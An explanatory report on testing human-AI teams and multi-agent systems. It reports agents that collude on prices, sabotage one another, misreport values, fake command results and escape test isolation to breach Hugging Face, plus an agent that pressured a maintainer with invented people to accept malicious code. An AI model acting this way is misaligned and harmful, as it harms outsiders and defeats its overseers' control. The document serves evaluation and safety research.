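Some combinations of a person and an AI outperform either one alone. *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Woelfle and colleagues in which people and AI together judged the quality of systematic reviews with 89% to 96% accuracy, better than either achieved alone. Berger and colleagues note that gains are well documented when a person and an AI make independent judgements and a formula combines them. Averaging cancels some of the errors that the two don't share, but a person who has seen the AI's answer is more likely to make the same errors as the AI.

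A team's results also depend on whether the person or the AI performs better alone. In the 2024 meta-analysis, teams tended to achieve synergy when the person was better than the AI and to lose accuracy when the AI was better. A person who knows more can use good suggestions and discard bad ones, while a person who knows less can easily discard good ones. With generative AI, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people improved most over working alone when the AI was better than they were. The two findings are compatible, because a weak performer with a strong assistant can improve a great deal and still do worse than the assistant would alone.

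Dividing the work may also help. In the 2026 analysis, teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, although the researchers call this result exploratory. Kulveit and colleagues describe a creative writing experiment by Chen and Chan. Non-experts came closer to expert quality when a model commented on their drafts, but experts did worse when the model wrote the draft, because they stayed too close to its text. The description of the unit under test should therefore include the role that a company gives the AI, along with the model's name and version.

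### Why the person and the AI lose accuracy together

Incomplete questions explain part of the loss in the medical trial, but an approver who has all the information can still make the wrong decision. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, people may accept a wrong recommendation because its source seems authoritative, or reject a right one because they don't understand it. A participant in the medical trial justified a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Over-reliance and under-reliance need opposite remedies, so testers should count separately how often people follow bad advice and how often they override good advice, rather than combine the two in a single accuracy score.

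Explanations don't reliably fix over-reliance. Richard and colleagues cite research in which explanations made it worse, for instance by making an answer sound more plausible. Vaccaro and colleagues nevertheless found that working with an AI improved people's performance more, compared with working alone, when the AI explained itself. Explanations may make people follow the AI more often, which could account for both findings. This would raise people's scores when the AI is better at the task than they are, but it wouldn't help them catch its mistakes.

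Supervisors can also lose situation awareness, their grasp of what the system is doing and what it is likely to do next. Richard and colleagues summarise decades of research on pilots, operators and other supervisors of machines. More automation generally improves routine performance and lowers workload, but supervisors then notice failures later and need time to work out what has happened before they can step in. The time available often predicts a successful takeover better than the supervisor's experience does. A test of only routine cases would therefore favour the most automated design and miss its main drawback, so testers have to make the automation fail while somebody is supervising it.

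The person and the AI also change with repeated use. People become less vigilant after a long series of accurate outputs. They may also lose trust, as the laboratory novices did, when an assistant is less useful than they expected. An agent with a memory adapts to the person. If the planning agent keeps notes on which orders the finance officer rejected, the agent could learn to write summaries that get approved, even if the orders are no better. A one-hour session with a fresh agent and an attentive volunteer would not reveal any of these changes.

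### Testing the approver

A company can satisfy its own rules by having a person click "approve", so the presence of an approver is weak evidence that bad orders get stopped. Richard and colleagues argue that oversight depends on whether the designer makes risky moments stand out, gives the person enough time to intervene, and keeps the number of decisions within what a person can attend to. If the person approves nearly everything, the system is in effect making the decisions. Richard and colleagues leave the question of how to measure oversight to studies with human participants.

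The most direct measure is the share of planted errors that the approver catches. For example, the testers could slip 20 faulty orders into a batch of 500 and block payment on them, so a missed error does no damage. Suppose the approver rejects 12 of the faulty orders and 24 of the 480 sound ones. The catch rate is 60%, and the false-alarm rate is 5%. The approval rate, 92.8%, is much less informative, because somebody who rejected 36 orders at random would have the same approval rate and catch only one or two of the errors.

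The kind of error matters as much as the number of errors. Even a careful approver can't tell from the one-line summary that tax is missing, so testers should give the same orders to a second group who see the full quotation. They should also compare the approver with simple software that checks each invoice against the budget, because it would catch every overspend no matter how many invoices it checked.

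Measuring the catch rate precisely takes a long time. If an approver catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 78%. Narrowing this to within ten points either way takes roughly 90 planted errors. If testers plant them at a realistic rate of one in a hundred orders, the approver has to process about 9,000 orders. Planting errors more densely saves time, but an approver who keeps finding errors will stay alert, so the measured catch rate will be higher than in normal work. Testers can at least report the density they used and compare the errors caught early in a shift with those caught late.

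### Interactive evaluation and the objections to it

The trials above are interactive evaluations, which follow a whole conversation, or many conversations over several weeks, and measure what happens to the user as well as what the model writes. A static test scores each answer separately, even when a person does the scoring. Interactive evaluation matters most for harms that build up gradually, such as emotional dependence or the habit of accepting advice unchecked, because each message may look harmless on its own.

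The test designer has to start with what the user wants and how the user works with the AI. Delegating a whole order is different from asking for comments on one. The designer then chooses what to measure, such as the user's beliefs, their later actions, or the quality of the work they produce. Live participants give the most control but cost the most. Logs of real conversations are more authentic, but they raise privacy problems and make it hard to tell what caused what. Simulated users are cheap and allow tests that would be unethical with real people, such as testing for emotional dependence in children. If a trial with people shows that a particular habit in a model's writing changes what users do, testers can then look for that habit with a cheap static test.

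Kulveit and colleagues want this kind of test to become a normal part of AI research. They argue that developers improve what benchmarks measure, so benchmarks that pit AI against people encourage systems that replace people, while skills such as asking a useful question go unrewarded. They cite work by Bansal and colleagues in which the most accurate AI was not always the best teammate, because people found it harder to predict. As a first step, they propose testing software developers and an AI on real problems from open-source projects under four conditions: the person alone, the AI alone, both working at the same time, and both taking turns. Researchers would count solved problems, record whether people were right to accept or override the AI's suggestions, and test people's unaided skill before and after. The paper reports no experiment, so the proposal is still untested.

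To limit the cost of human trials, Kulveit and colleagues would reserve them for systems close to deployment, after screening models with ordinary benchmarks and refining them with stand-ins for users. The medical trial shows a risk in using stand-ins, because its simulated patients would have given developers false confidence. But it also shows that human trials needn't be very expensive. At £2.25 each, the participants' pay came to about £3,000, not counting the doctors, the platform or the researchers' time. The laboratory trial was far more demanding, with over 22,000 hours of attendance.

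People also vary, which makes results noisy. Having each participant work both with and without the AI can reduce this noise, although what they learn from the AI may carry over into the unaided tasks. Differences in skill at using AI are harder to deal with. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting safety tests in chemistry and biology, describes interviews in which researchers said that participants often used the AI less than expected and sometimes relied on it too much. Training everyone beforehand can help, but when Hong and colleagues gave all their participants four hours of training, some of those with AI still hardly used the models.

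*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05. To keep an 80% chance of detecting a real effect under the stricter threshold, a trial must recruit about 70% more people.

The hardest objection to answer is that models change faster than trials finish. Bean and colleagues collected their last data in October 2024 and published in February 2026. In the laboratory trial, participants gained access to GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so its results don't come from one fixed set of models. The guidelines recommend using the same model version throughout a study. This makes the results easier to interpret, but people may be using a different model by the time they are published.

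A developer could reuse the ten medical scenarios and the doctors' answers to get an AI-alone score for a new model the same day. But for the 2024 models, that score was a poor guide to how well people would do with them, so the arm with 600 human responses most needs repeating.

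## How do surprises arise when AI agents interact?

The likeness between copies of one model makes agents easier to test than people, but it also causes some failures of its own.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort failures into three modes, depending on what the agents are trying to achieve and whether anyone wants them to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together, as when two purchasing agents order the same laptops. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as when two departments' assistants fight over one budget. In collusion, agents cooperate where they should compete, as when the sales agents of rival suppliers keep prices high. The taxonomy also lists seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. The purchasing examples here are invented:

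| Risk factor | Meaning | Example in purchasing |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others don't | A supplier's agent knows the buyer's budget |
| Network effects | A small change in the agents or their connections changes the whole group | One wrong price reaches every agent through shared notes |
| Selection pressures | Training, or the choice of which agents to keep, rewards bad behaviour | The company keeps whichever agent gets most orders approved |
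| Destabilising dynamics | Agents adapt to one another in a feedback loop | Two bidding agents keep outbidding each other |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises or build a reputation | A buyer's agent turns down a genuine discount |
| Emergent agency | A group gains goals or abilities that its members lack | Agents that each handle one step jointly get round a spending limit |
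| Multi-agent security | Groups are open to new kinds of attack | A fake supplier's message passes from agent to agent |

The factors overlap, and Hammond and colleagues don't claim the list is complete. The list can help testers decide where to look for failures, but it doesn't show how often they occur. Two sets of experiments from 2026 provide some numbers. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes tests of groups of the company's own Claude models. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Huang, Jiang and colleagues built small simulations of 15 risks and ran most of the simulations three to ten times per condition.

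### Similar agents make the same choice

Two agents with the same model, instructions and information will often make the same decision. If the decision is bad, the result is a correlated failure, in which many agents make the same error at once because they share a model, a context or an environment. When Anthropic started 30 agents on building a computer game at the same moment, 18 gave their working copy of the code the same name. In another test, agents were told to build something impressive, and over half chose one of two kinds of program, although they could have discussed their choices first.

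Agents that all respond to scarcity in the same way can bring a system down. Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited capacity. An agent can improve its chances of getting a job accepted by asking more often, as long as the others don't do the same. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,000 requests. A single run shows how bad the problem can get, but not what is typical.

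In a simulation by Huang and colleagues, five agents shared a server with 20 units of computing power, and each could request between 2 and 8 units. If the total exceeded 20, the server gave each agent its request multiplied by (20/total)². Five requests for 4 units are met in full, while five requests for 8 leave each agent with only 2. But if one agent asks for 8 while the others ask for 4, it gets about 5.6 and they get 2.8, so each agent has an incentive to ask for more. The agents overloaded the server under all three versions of their instructions, though the losses were smaller when they were told to put avoiding overload ahead of their own results.

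Agents can also get in each other's way when they share work. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a game, and measured how many of their proposed code changes ended up in the finished program. Groups of 80 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively, but abandoned many that conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and got most of their changes accepted. A tester therefore couldn't tell from the number of accepted changes alone whether agents had worked together or avoided each other's files. Assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference, much as in the simulated consultancies Shen and colleagues studied.

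### Collusion with and without a private channel

Suppose several sellers offer the same product and the cheapest one wins the sale. A seller who undercuts the others earns more at first, but if rivals respond by cutting their own prices, everyone earns less afterward. Sellers who can see each other's prices may therefore keep them high without agreeing to do so.

Anthropic tested groups of three to eight agents, each instructed to maximise its own profit and paying the same wholesale price. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Without a direct channel, they matched prices to the penny through a public list. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but matching prices alone don't prove it, because fierce competition also pushes sellers to the same price, close to cost. To tell which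 happened, testers need to know how far the price was above cost, which Anthropic doesn't report for these runs.

Huang and colleagues found collusion less often. Their three sellers had a unit cost of 10 and could broadcast messages over ten rounds. The researchers counted a run as collusive if prices climbed or stayed at 15 or more. This happened in one of five runs with basic instructions, in none of five when the instructions favoured long-term returns, and in three of five when the instructions also gave the sellers a patient, reward-seeking personality. With so few runs, the differences could easily be due to chance.

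The same study tested whether agents would invent a secret code. One agent had to convey a number to another while a third blocked any message that contained a number. The first agent failed in all ten runs. All the agents used GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, so the result is weak evidence about stronger models.

A company that uses pricing agents can usefully test them by removing the private channel, but this is not a sufficient safeguard. The company also has to compare the agents' prices with what competing sellers would charge.

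### Trusting too much and sharing too little

A group can have all the facts it needs and still choose wrongly. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, while facts known to only one agent each showed that the other was better. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Over 400 episodes per model, groups running Mythos 5 were right about 85% of the time and groups running the other models between 17% and 36%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The same thing happens in experiments with people. Members don't mention what only they know, or they stop pressing it once the others agree.

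Agents can also be too trusting. In another experiment, Anthropic had an agent make decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could have found the liar by comparing them, but nobody had warned it that a source might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

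An agent told to be more sceptical might catch a liar, but it might also dismiss the one colleague who knows the decisive fact. Testers who change such instructions therefore need to test again for both problems.

Conformity can make a group's mistake last. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, simulated groups of 50 copies of one model, each supporting one of two opinions, A or B. They repeatedly picked a copy, showed it the others' opinions and asked for its own. Let m be the balance of opinion, from −1 (everyone supports B) to 1 (everyone supports A). The probability that a copy chooses A is close to

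P(m) = ½ {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

where tanh is an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1, β is the strength of conformity, and h is the model's own leaning towards A. For illustration, suppose β is 2 and h is 0.2. A copy then chooses A 69% of the time when the group is evenly split, but only 8% of the time when 90% of the group supports B. A group that starts there will settle with about 94% supporting B, against the model's own leaning. At this level of conformity, only a leaning stronger than about 0.27 would reliably bring it back.

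De Marzo and colleagues fitted this formula to nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. With Google's Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the pairs were in the range where a group can get stuck. But the same model always returned to supporting renewable energy over fossil fuels, even from a very lopsided start. The researchers call the stuck groups "misaligned", meaning they have settled against their model's usual preference, whether or not the outcome is harmful. They also warn that a small number of hostile agents could permanently change a group's opinion, but their main example used a large number, adding 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50.

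An agent that follows the majority will sometimes be right. In a simulation by Huang and colleagues, a moderator had to choose a remedy for a faulty phone after hearing from analysts, who were wrong about the cause, and engineers, who were right. When seven analysts outnumbered three engineers, the moderator abandoned its correct starting view in all four runs. When seven engineers outnumbered three analysts, it abandoned its incorrect view in three of the four. Because it mostly followed the larger side in both cases, a test with only correct majorities would have made it look like a good judge of evidence. In a similar test with news stories, seven agents relied on popular sources and three on expert ones, and the summarising agent accepted a false story in six of ten runs.

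### How errors spread or fade along a chain

Suppose an error survives each handoff with probability p, and each agent that receives it passes its work to k others. On average, the number of agents with the error is multiplied by p × k at each step. In a straight chain, k is 1, so the error can't multiply. If p is 0.8, it survives three handoffs about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). If each agent writes to three others, the number of agents with the error grows 2.4 times at each step, until it has reached most of the group. This is how the layout of a system can decide an error's fate, as Richard and colleagues maintain. (The sum assumes that agents don't check with each other and that no two write to the same colleague.)

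*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect for ideas designed to make agents pass them on. These ranged from a harmless love of whales to the belief that AI should dominate people. One of six coding agents started with the idea, which often spread when that agent could write to all the others, but few agents adopted it when the first agent could write to only one, which had to persuade the rest. Ideas also changed along longer chains, as agents reworded them or mixed them with their existing instructions. In one case, agents kept inviting each other to join a "chain of minds" after the original argument for AI rights had disappeared. A tester who counts only how many agents repeat a message will miss changes in its content.

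Useful information can be lost in the same way. Huang and colleagues had three agents turn a technical report into an advertisement. Only the first agent saw the report, and each of the others saw only the previous agent's text. GPT-5 rated how far the advertisement departed from the report, from 1 (accurate) to 10 (fabricated). The average ratings for five products ranged from 5.7 to 7.3. Of the 61 distortions GPT-5 identified, 32 were omissions and 24 were exaggerations. A caveat is easy to drop when shortening a text, as when the approver's one-line summary left out "excluding tax". But the study had no comparison in which one agent wrote the advertisement from the full report. Since advertisements tend to exaggerate anyway, we can't tell how much of the distortion came from the handoffs.

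Besides the connections between agents, p depends on how agents treat what they receive. In a chain of five medical agents, Huang and colleagues had one agent propose the correct treatment and the next, playing a senior doctor, propose a wrong one. Two more agents then checked the plan and wrote the final version. When the instructions didn't mention the doctor's seniority, the final plan was correct in all ten runs. When the instructions for the last two agents described the doctor as highly experienced, the plan was wrong in all ten, even though the instructions also warned that authorities can be mistaken. The checker didn't prevent the error, partly because its job covered only allergies, dosage and similar dangers.

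Errors can also arise at the start of a chain. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4o asked for clarification when it received an ambiguous request directly. It never did so in four scenarios, run three times each, in a travel-booking system and a share-trading system built from the same model. For example, the first agent picked one of several towns called Springfield, and the booking agents received that guess as a fact. The first agent's role instructions are a likelier cause than the multi-agent set-up, which Huang and colleagues blame, because it guessed before any other agent had acted. If so, a component test of that agent with its real instructions would have caught the problem.

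Sometimes an agent gains from passing on false information. In another simulation, one drone relayed the values of map squares to a second drone, which had no other source. The first drone's instructions were to maximise the team's score first and its own second. It misreported 72 of 128 values, with at least one false report in each of the eight runs, and often made good squares look worse so that it could take them itself. Giving the second drone the original map would prevent this. Access to the source would also let the agent that finishes an advertisement check for missing caveats, but Huang and colleagues note that it is expensive to have every agent read everything.

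### When agents have incompatible goals

Anthropic based its test of conflict on behaviour it had seen in real use. Three copies of the same model each had to translate the same program into a different programming language, and none knew about the others. Each agent's instructions were reasonable, but the program couldn't end up in three languages. The researchers watched for four hours and repeated the test 120 times per model.

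Each agent found that someone kept undoing its work. With every model tested, the agents soon treated this as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage each other while protecting their own changes. They interfered with each other's programs, blocked each other's access and disguised what they had done.

The conflict ended differently depending on the model. 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, in which all three agents agreed on a way to stop. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours, and in many of the successful ones the agents apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a person to decide.

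Despite the 98% figure, Mythos 5 did not behave peacefully throughout. In some runs, one agent locked the others out, then restored their access before agreeing to a truce. In several others, the agents held a contest to see which programming language ran fastest, and the losers gave up what their users had asked for. One agent favoured performance measures that looked neutral but would probably help it win. Testers therefore need to record how many runs end in a truce, what happened beforehand, and whether the users would have accepted the terms.

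### Rules, incentives and failed safeguards

The remaining seven simulations by Huang and colleagues mostly concern competition and rigid roles:

| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Agents A, B and C need 30 hours of computing but share 20 cheap hours; an agent that finishes a stage can move another up the queue | A moved C ahead of B in 4 of 6 runs; when this was free, A and C tended to use all the cheap hours |
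| Three agents divide up a project that includes unrewarding steps | With two such steps, all 3 runs left work unclaimed |
| A seller bargains with a buyer | When it knew the buyer's limit, the seller took up to 56% or 68% of the possible gain, depending on the prices |
| Three agents with different cultural customs plan a festival | 1 of 3 runs reached the target level of agreement, compared with 3 of 3 with a mediator |
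| Agents trade shares on a user's mistaken instructions | 1 of 12 runs changed course early |
| One agent divides a market report among three workers | All 18 runs duplicated some work |
| A packing agent loses points while waiting for a slower picking agent | It took over picking in 9 of 10 runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash and none of 10 with GPT-4o mini |

Some of these results are not clearly failures. In some of the share-trading runs, the user had ordered the agents never to sell "under any circumstances", so obeying was at least defensible. Many warehouse managers would also be pleased if an idle packer helped with picking.

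Huang and colleagues conclude that safeguards for individual agents can't prevent these risks on their own. The safeguards they tested were mostly changes to the agents' instructions. Warning that authorities can be wrong didn't protect the medical plan, and telling agents that the project would fail if any step stayed unclaimed didn't get the unrewarding steps done. Putting the system's needs first reduced server overloading but didn't end it. The researchers also say warnings against collusion are often insufficient, but none of their three pricing conditions included such a warning.

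Other measures worked better. An $80 fee for moving another agent up the queue made the alliance between A and C temporary. In the festival simulation, the agent that already summarised the discussion was told to mediate by proposing compromises. This too changed only the instructions, so the study doesn't show that instructions are useless. They seem to help more when they give an agent something to do about the group's problem than when they only warn it.

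### How far these results apply

Most of these groups were copies of one model in settings researchers had designed to provoke a particular failure. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and many won't be Claude models. This should make correlated failures less common, although agents from different companies may be worse at understanding each other. The models that Huang and colleagues name are also old. The reported failure rates are most useful as evidence that a failure can happen, and a company would have to repeat the tests with its own agents to find out how often it does.

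Newer models did better in several of Anthropic's experiments, but not uniformly. It found that more capable models don't necessarily coordinate better and can take forceful action sooner. In one set of tests by Papadopoulos and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completely resisted harmful instructions designed to spread, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

The spread of bad ideas between agents seems easy to limit at present. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a short warning in an agent's instructions made it almost completely immune, even after they tried to redesign the ideas to overcome the warning. Agents with a task were also less likely to pass ideas on, mostly because the task distracted them. The researchers found no evidence that bad ideas spread very successfully on Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, and call the risk "real but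 currently limited".

Instructions may be less effective against gradual changes in behaviour. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) describes experiments in which three agents repeatedly played games that set each player's interest against the group's. Agents with default settings drifted towards anti-social behaviour, and repeating their original instructions often made this worse. One possible reason is that an agent can recognise and refuse an instruction to copy a message, whereas gradual drift involves no single message to refuse.

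## What did the agent incidents of 2026 show about test boundaries?

In those experiments, researchers chose which agents would interact. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a test in which agents were not supposed to interact, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Roughly 700 then helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident and its causes. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was written by three outside researchers from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Because the transcripts were too long for three people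 to read, the researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. They caught several mistakes in its work. Their counts of messages are probably more reliable than their counts of motives.

### What OpenAI meant to test and what took part

The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether an agent can break into software through one specified flaw. An agent proves it has succeeded by submitting a "flag", a piece of data hidden behind the software's defences. OpenAI gave each agent a single task and its own container, a walled-off environment without direct internet access, so the intended unit under test was one agent working on one task. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of these runs, some lasting days.

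The runs shared an internal service that OpenAI had provided so that agents could install software without contacting the public internet. Agents noticed traces of each other's activity there, and on 8 July one that was stuck on its task left a request for help. Within hours, more than 50 agents were writing to one another. By 13 July they had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and had also used the service to reach the live internet.

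| | What OpenAI planned | What took part |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | One per task | About 1,200 agents in contact |
| Environment | A separate container for each run | A shared message board and the live internet |
| Outsiders | None | Hugging Face, and users of several online services whose leaked credentials the agents used |
| Duration | A single run | Messages and credentials that outlasted the runs |

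The agents also divided the work. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 agents that METR sampled had received work that originated with that agent. After a case of mistaken identity, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically.

Many of the agents had a task that no agent could solve in the intended way. They soon worked out what their flags must be, but expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained any other way. METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI ran no such transcript check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

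Once the agents were cooperating, a run's score no longer measured what one agent could do alone. Agents with the same task formed teams, which could raise their scores. Others ran experiments that were likely to end their own run, because the results might help other agents. One agent that still had a large budget reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." In about 7% of the transcripts, agents also faked the results of some commands. The fakes METR found were small, obvious trials, but they show that agents could alter some of the testers' own records.

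The runs also did not start fresh. Agents had been leaving each other notes in the same service since May, when one asked for a missing file during a training run. OpenAI rebuilt the service on 6 July and erased the messages, but two days later agents had a new message board running using a different method. Erasing the messages had not changed the model, and OpenAI later found that training had rewarded this kind of improvised communication. On 19 July, agents running another model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of the service.

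OpenAI staff had seen parts of this early. On 27 June, they traced a security alert to ExploitGym agents that were using the service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. A week later, the agents' traffic overloaded the service. OpenAI closed the security holes it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. At that point, the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't know about the message board or why it mattered. OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made it public.

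### An outsider who never agreed to take part

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a smaller incident in the same month. It ran a hacking exercise on simulated networks 122 times, using seven models. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run.

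In this case, no agent escaped from its container. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. The task covered only the simulated network, but AISI hadn't told the agents what they must not do on the internet.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but it acknowledges that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on human vigilance.

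Unlike the participants in the medical and laboratory trials, the maintainer did not know they were part of a test and had not agreed to it. Their judgement was still one of the test's last safeguards.

AISI's runs also came into contact with one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. This contact makes it hard to estimate how prone each model is to unsanctioned actions. Such actions occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, about a sevenfold difference in rate. But most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and if the messages and instructions it left drew in later agents, the nine runs amount to fewer separate cases.

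### Why the agents did it

One explanation is that the group made its members behave worse. Many of the OpenAI agents recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task, and one gave this reason for carrying on: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in. METR describes one agent that refused to take part, and found none that tried to alert a person. Anderson concludes from the public evidence that the group made the agents' existing failings worse, though he is unsure by how much. The group also made the agents more capable, because hundreds of them could build on whatever one discovered.

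However, agents mostly found the board while they were already looking for a way to cheat. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than about 6% of the agents used it, and METR studied only those. They may have been the agents most willing to break rules, or the ones with impossible tasks and plenty of time. According to OpenAI, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Participation also varied with how much reasoning OpenAI allowed an agent.

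Some agents misbehaved without encouragement from other agents. On 8 May, before the first known message between agents, one stuck on a spreadsheet task tried to get round the network controls. Agents can also misbehave when their task is possible. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules, but in others the agent overstepped even though it had the instructions it needed.

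The test conditions may also be to blame. OpenAI and AISI had both switched off the filters that block hacking, so that they could measure the most the models could do. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI restored the instructions and surrounding software that it uses in its coding product. The models' tendency to attack systems outside their task could then fall to less than 1% of its previous level. This is good evidence that safeguards can suppress the behaviour, but it doesn't explain why it arises without them. Better isolation would have protected Hugging Face whether or not the agents had influenced each other.

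The evidence supports a combination of these explanations. Agents that had learned in training to probe their surroundings got stuck, found an open channel, and used it to spread a few discoveries to hundreds of other agents. The agents' peers made them more able to attack, but it is still uncertain how much those peers also made them more willing to.

An experiment could settle whether joining a group makes agents more likely to cheat or whether agents already inclined to cheat merely find each other. Researchers would run one model in a sealed copy of the test and vary whether agents can reach a message board, whether their tasks are solvable, and whether the safeguards are on. They would assign the board at random instead of waiting for agents to find it, so that agents not inclined to cheat would read it too. If the group makes agents more likely to cheat, those with a board should try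 to attack outside systems more often than similar agents without one. If cheats merely find each other, both sets of agents should try about equally often, though those with a board may succeed more. Researchers would therefore have to count attempts as well as successes.

Existing transcripts could provide some of the answer sooner. Transcripts from agents that never found the board would show how many went out of bounds alone, and transcripts from agents that found it would show whether they had gone out of bounds before reading their first message. The experiment would need OpenAI's help, because the company has locked away the research model that made up about 95% of the agents in the attack. The Decoder reports that METR also wants investigators to establish how training and deployment produce the motives behind such incidents. METR's own visit to OpenAI did not cover the role of training.

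### How to find the real boundary

Testers can check whether runs are separate. For example, one run could leave a harmless marker, such as a random word, in every place where it can write, and another run could search for it. If the second run finds the marker, the two share a channel. Suppose the company with the purchasing assistant runs 50 tests against one dummy supplier website. The marker might show that the site saves baskets between runs, so that run 12 finds the laptops already reserved by run 11. Any error rate calculated as if the runs were independent would then be unreliable.

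This check covers only the routes somebody thought to try, and capable agents may find others. But it costs little compared with reconstructing an incident afterwards, for which METR used about $400,000 worth of model time in six days. Giving each run its own login also helps, because testers can then see which run wrote what. OpenAI's agents all shared one login until the July repairs.

Testers also have to watch for unplanned channels while the test is running. Warning signs include the same odd phrase in many transcripts, agents that refer to each other by name, and heavy traffic on a service that should be quiet. OpenAI has since expanded its automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning and estimates, with the benefit of hindsight, that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The alert in June shows that a warning achieves little unless somebody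 has a duty to act on it. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

When testers find a channel, they can close it or make it part of the test. Closing it makes sense if they want to know what one agent can do. But a company that will run many agents on shared systems also needs to know what they do when they discover one another, and a perfectly isolated test can't show that. The company could run some tests with the channel closed and others with a monitored copy open, away from the live internet.

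Test plans should also cover bystanders. Before a test begins, its designers can list the people an agent could reach and consider the worst it could do to them. AISI is building finer network controls and will now require a reason for granting internet access, which its hacking exercises had allowed by default. Restricting access may make the exercises less realistic, since a real attacker can use the whole internet.

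People outside the test are easier to overlook in ordinary tests. If the supplier-search agent asks real suppliers for quotations during a test, a salesperson may spend an afternoon pricing 40 laptops that nobody intends to buy. The company could ask the supplier's permission and pay for the salesperson's time, or it could use a dummy supplier and accept less realistic replies.

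## How is an interaction effect measured?

If OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems mainly when they had both an impossible task and a way to reach one another, a tester who changed one condition at a time would miss the problem. To find it, the tester needs a two-factor design, which runs all four combinations: both conditions, each one alone, and neither.

If A and B are the factors and Y is the share of runs that end badly, the interaction effect is

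I = Y(both) − Y(A only) − Y(B only) + Y(neither)

The last three terms subtract the rate that would result if the separate effects of A and B simply added up.

For the purchasing assistant, let A be a memory that the agents share, where they would otherwise keep separate notes. Let B be an approver who sees only summaries, where they would otherwise see full records. A run ends badly if the company pays more than its budget. With invented figures, the four rates might be:

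| | Approver sees full records | Approver sees only summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Agents keep separate notes | 2% | 3% |
| Agents share a memory | 3% | 12% |

Each factor alone raises the rate from 2% to 3%, so the two together would give 4% if they didn't interact. They give 12%, so the interaction effect, I, is 12 − 3 − 3 + 2 = 8 points. This might happen because the shared memory spreads a wrong price while the summary hides it from the approver.

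Chance also affects each of the four rates. A rate p measured over n runs has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, and the four variances add up, even for the rates that the formula subtracts. With 200 runs in each cell, the standard error of I (the typical size of its chance error) is

√[(0.0196 + 0.0291 + 0.0291 + 0.1056) / 200] ≈ 0.03

or 3 points. The true effect could then plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 14 points. With 50 runs per cell, the standard error is 6 points and the range runs from −4 to 20, so the tester couldn't rule out that the factors simply add up.

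### Adding or multiplying

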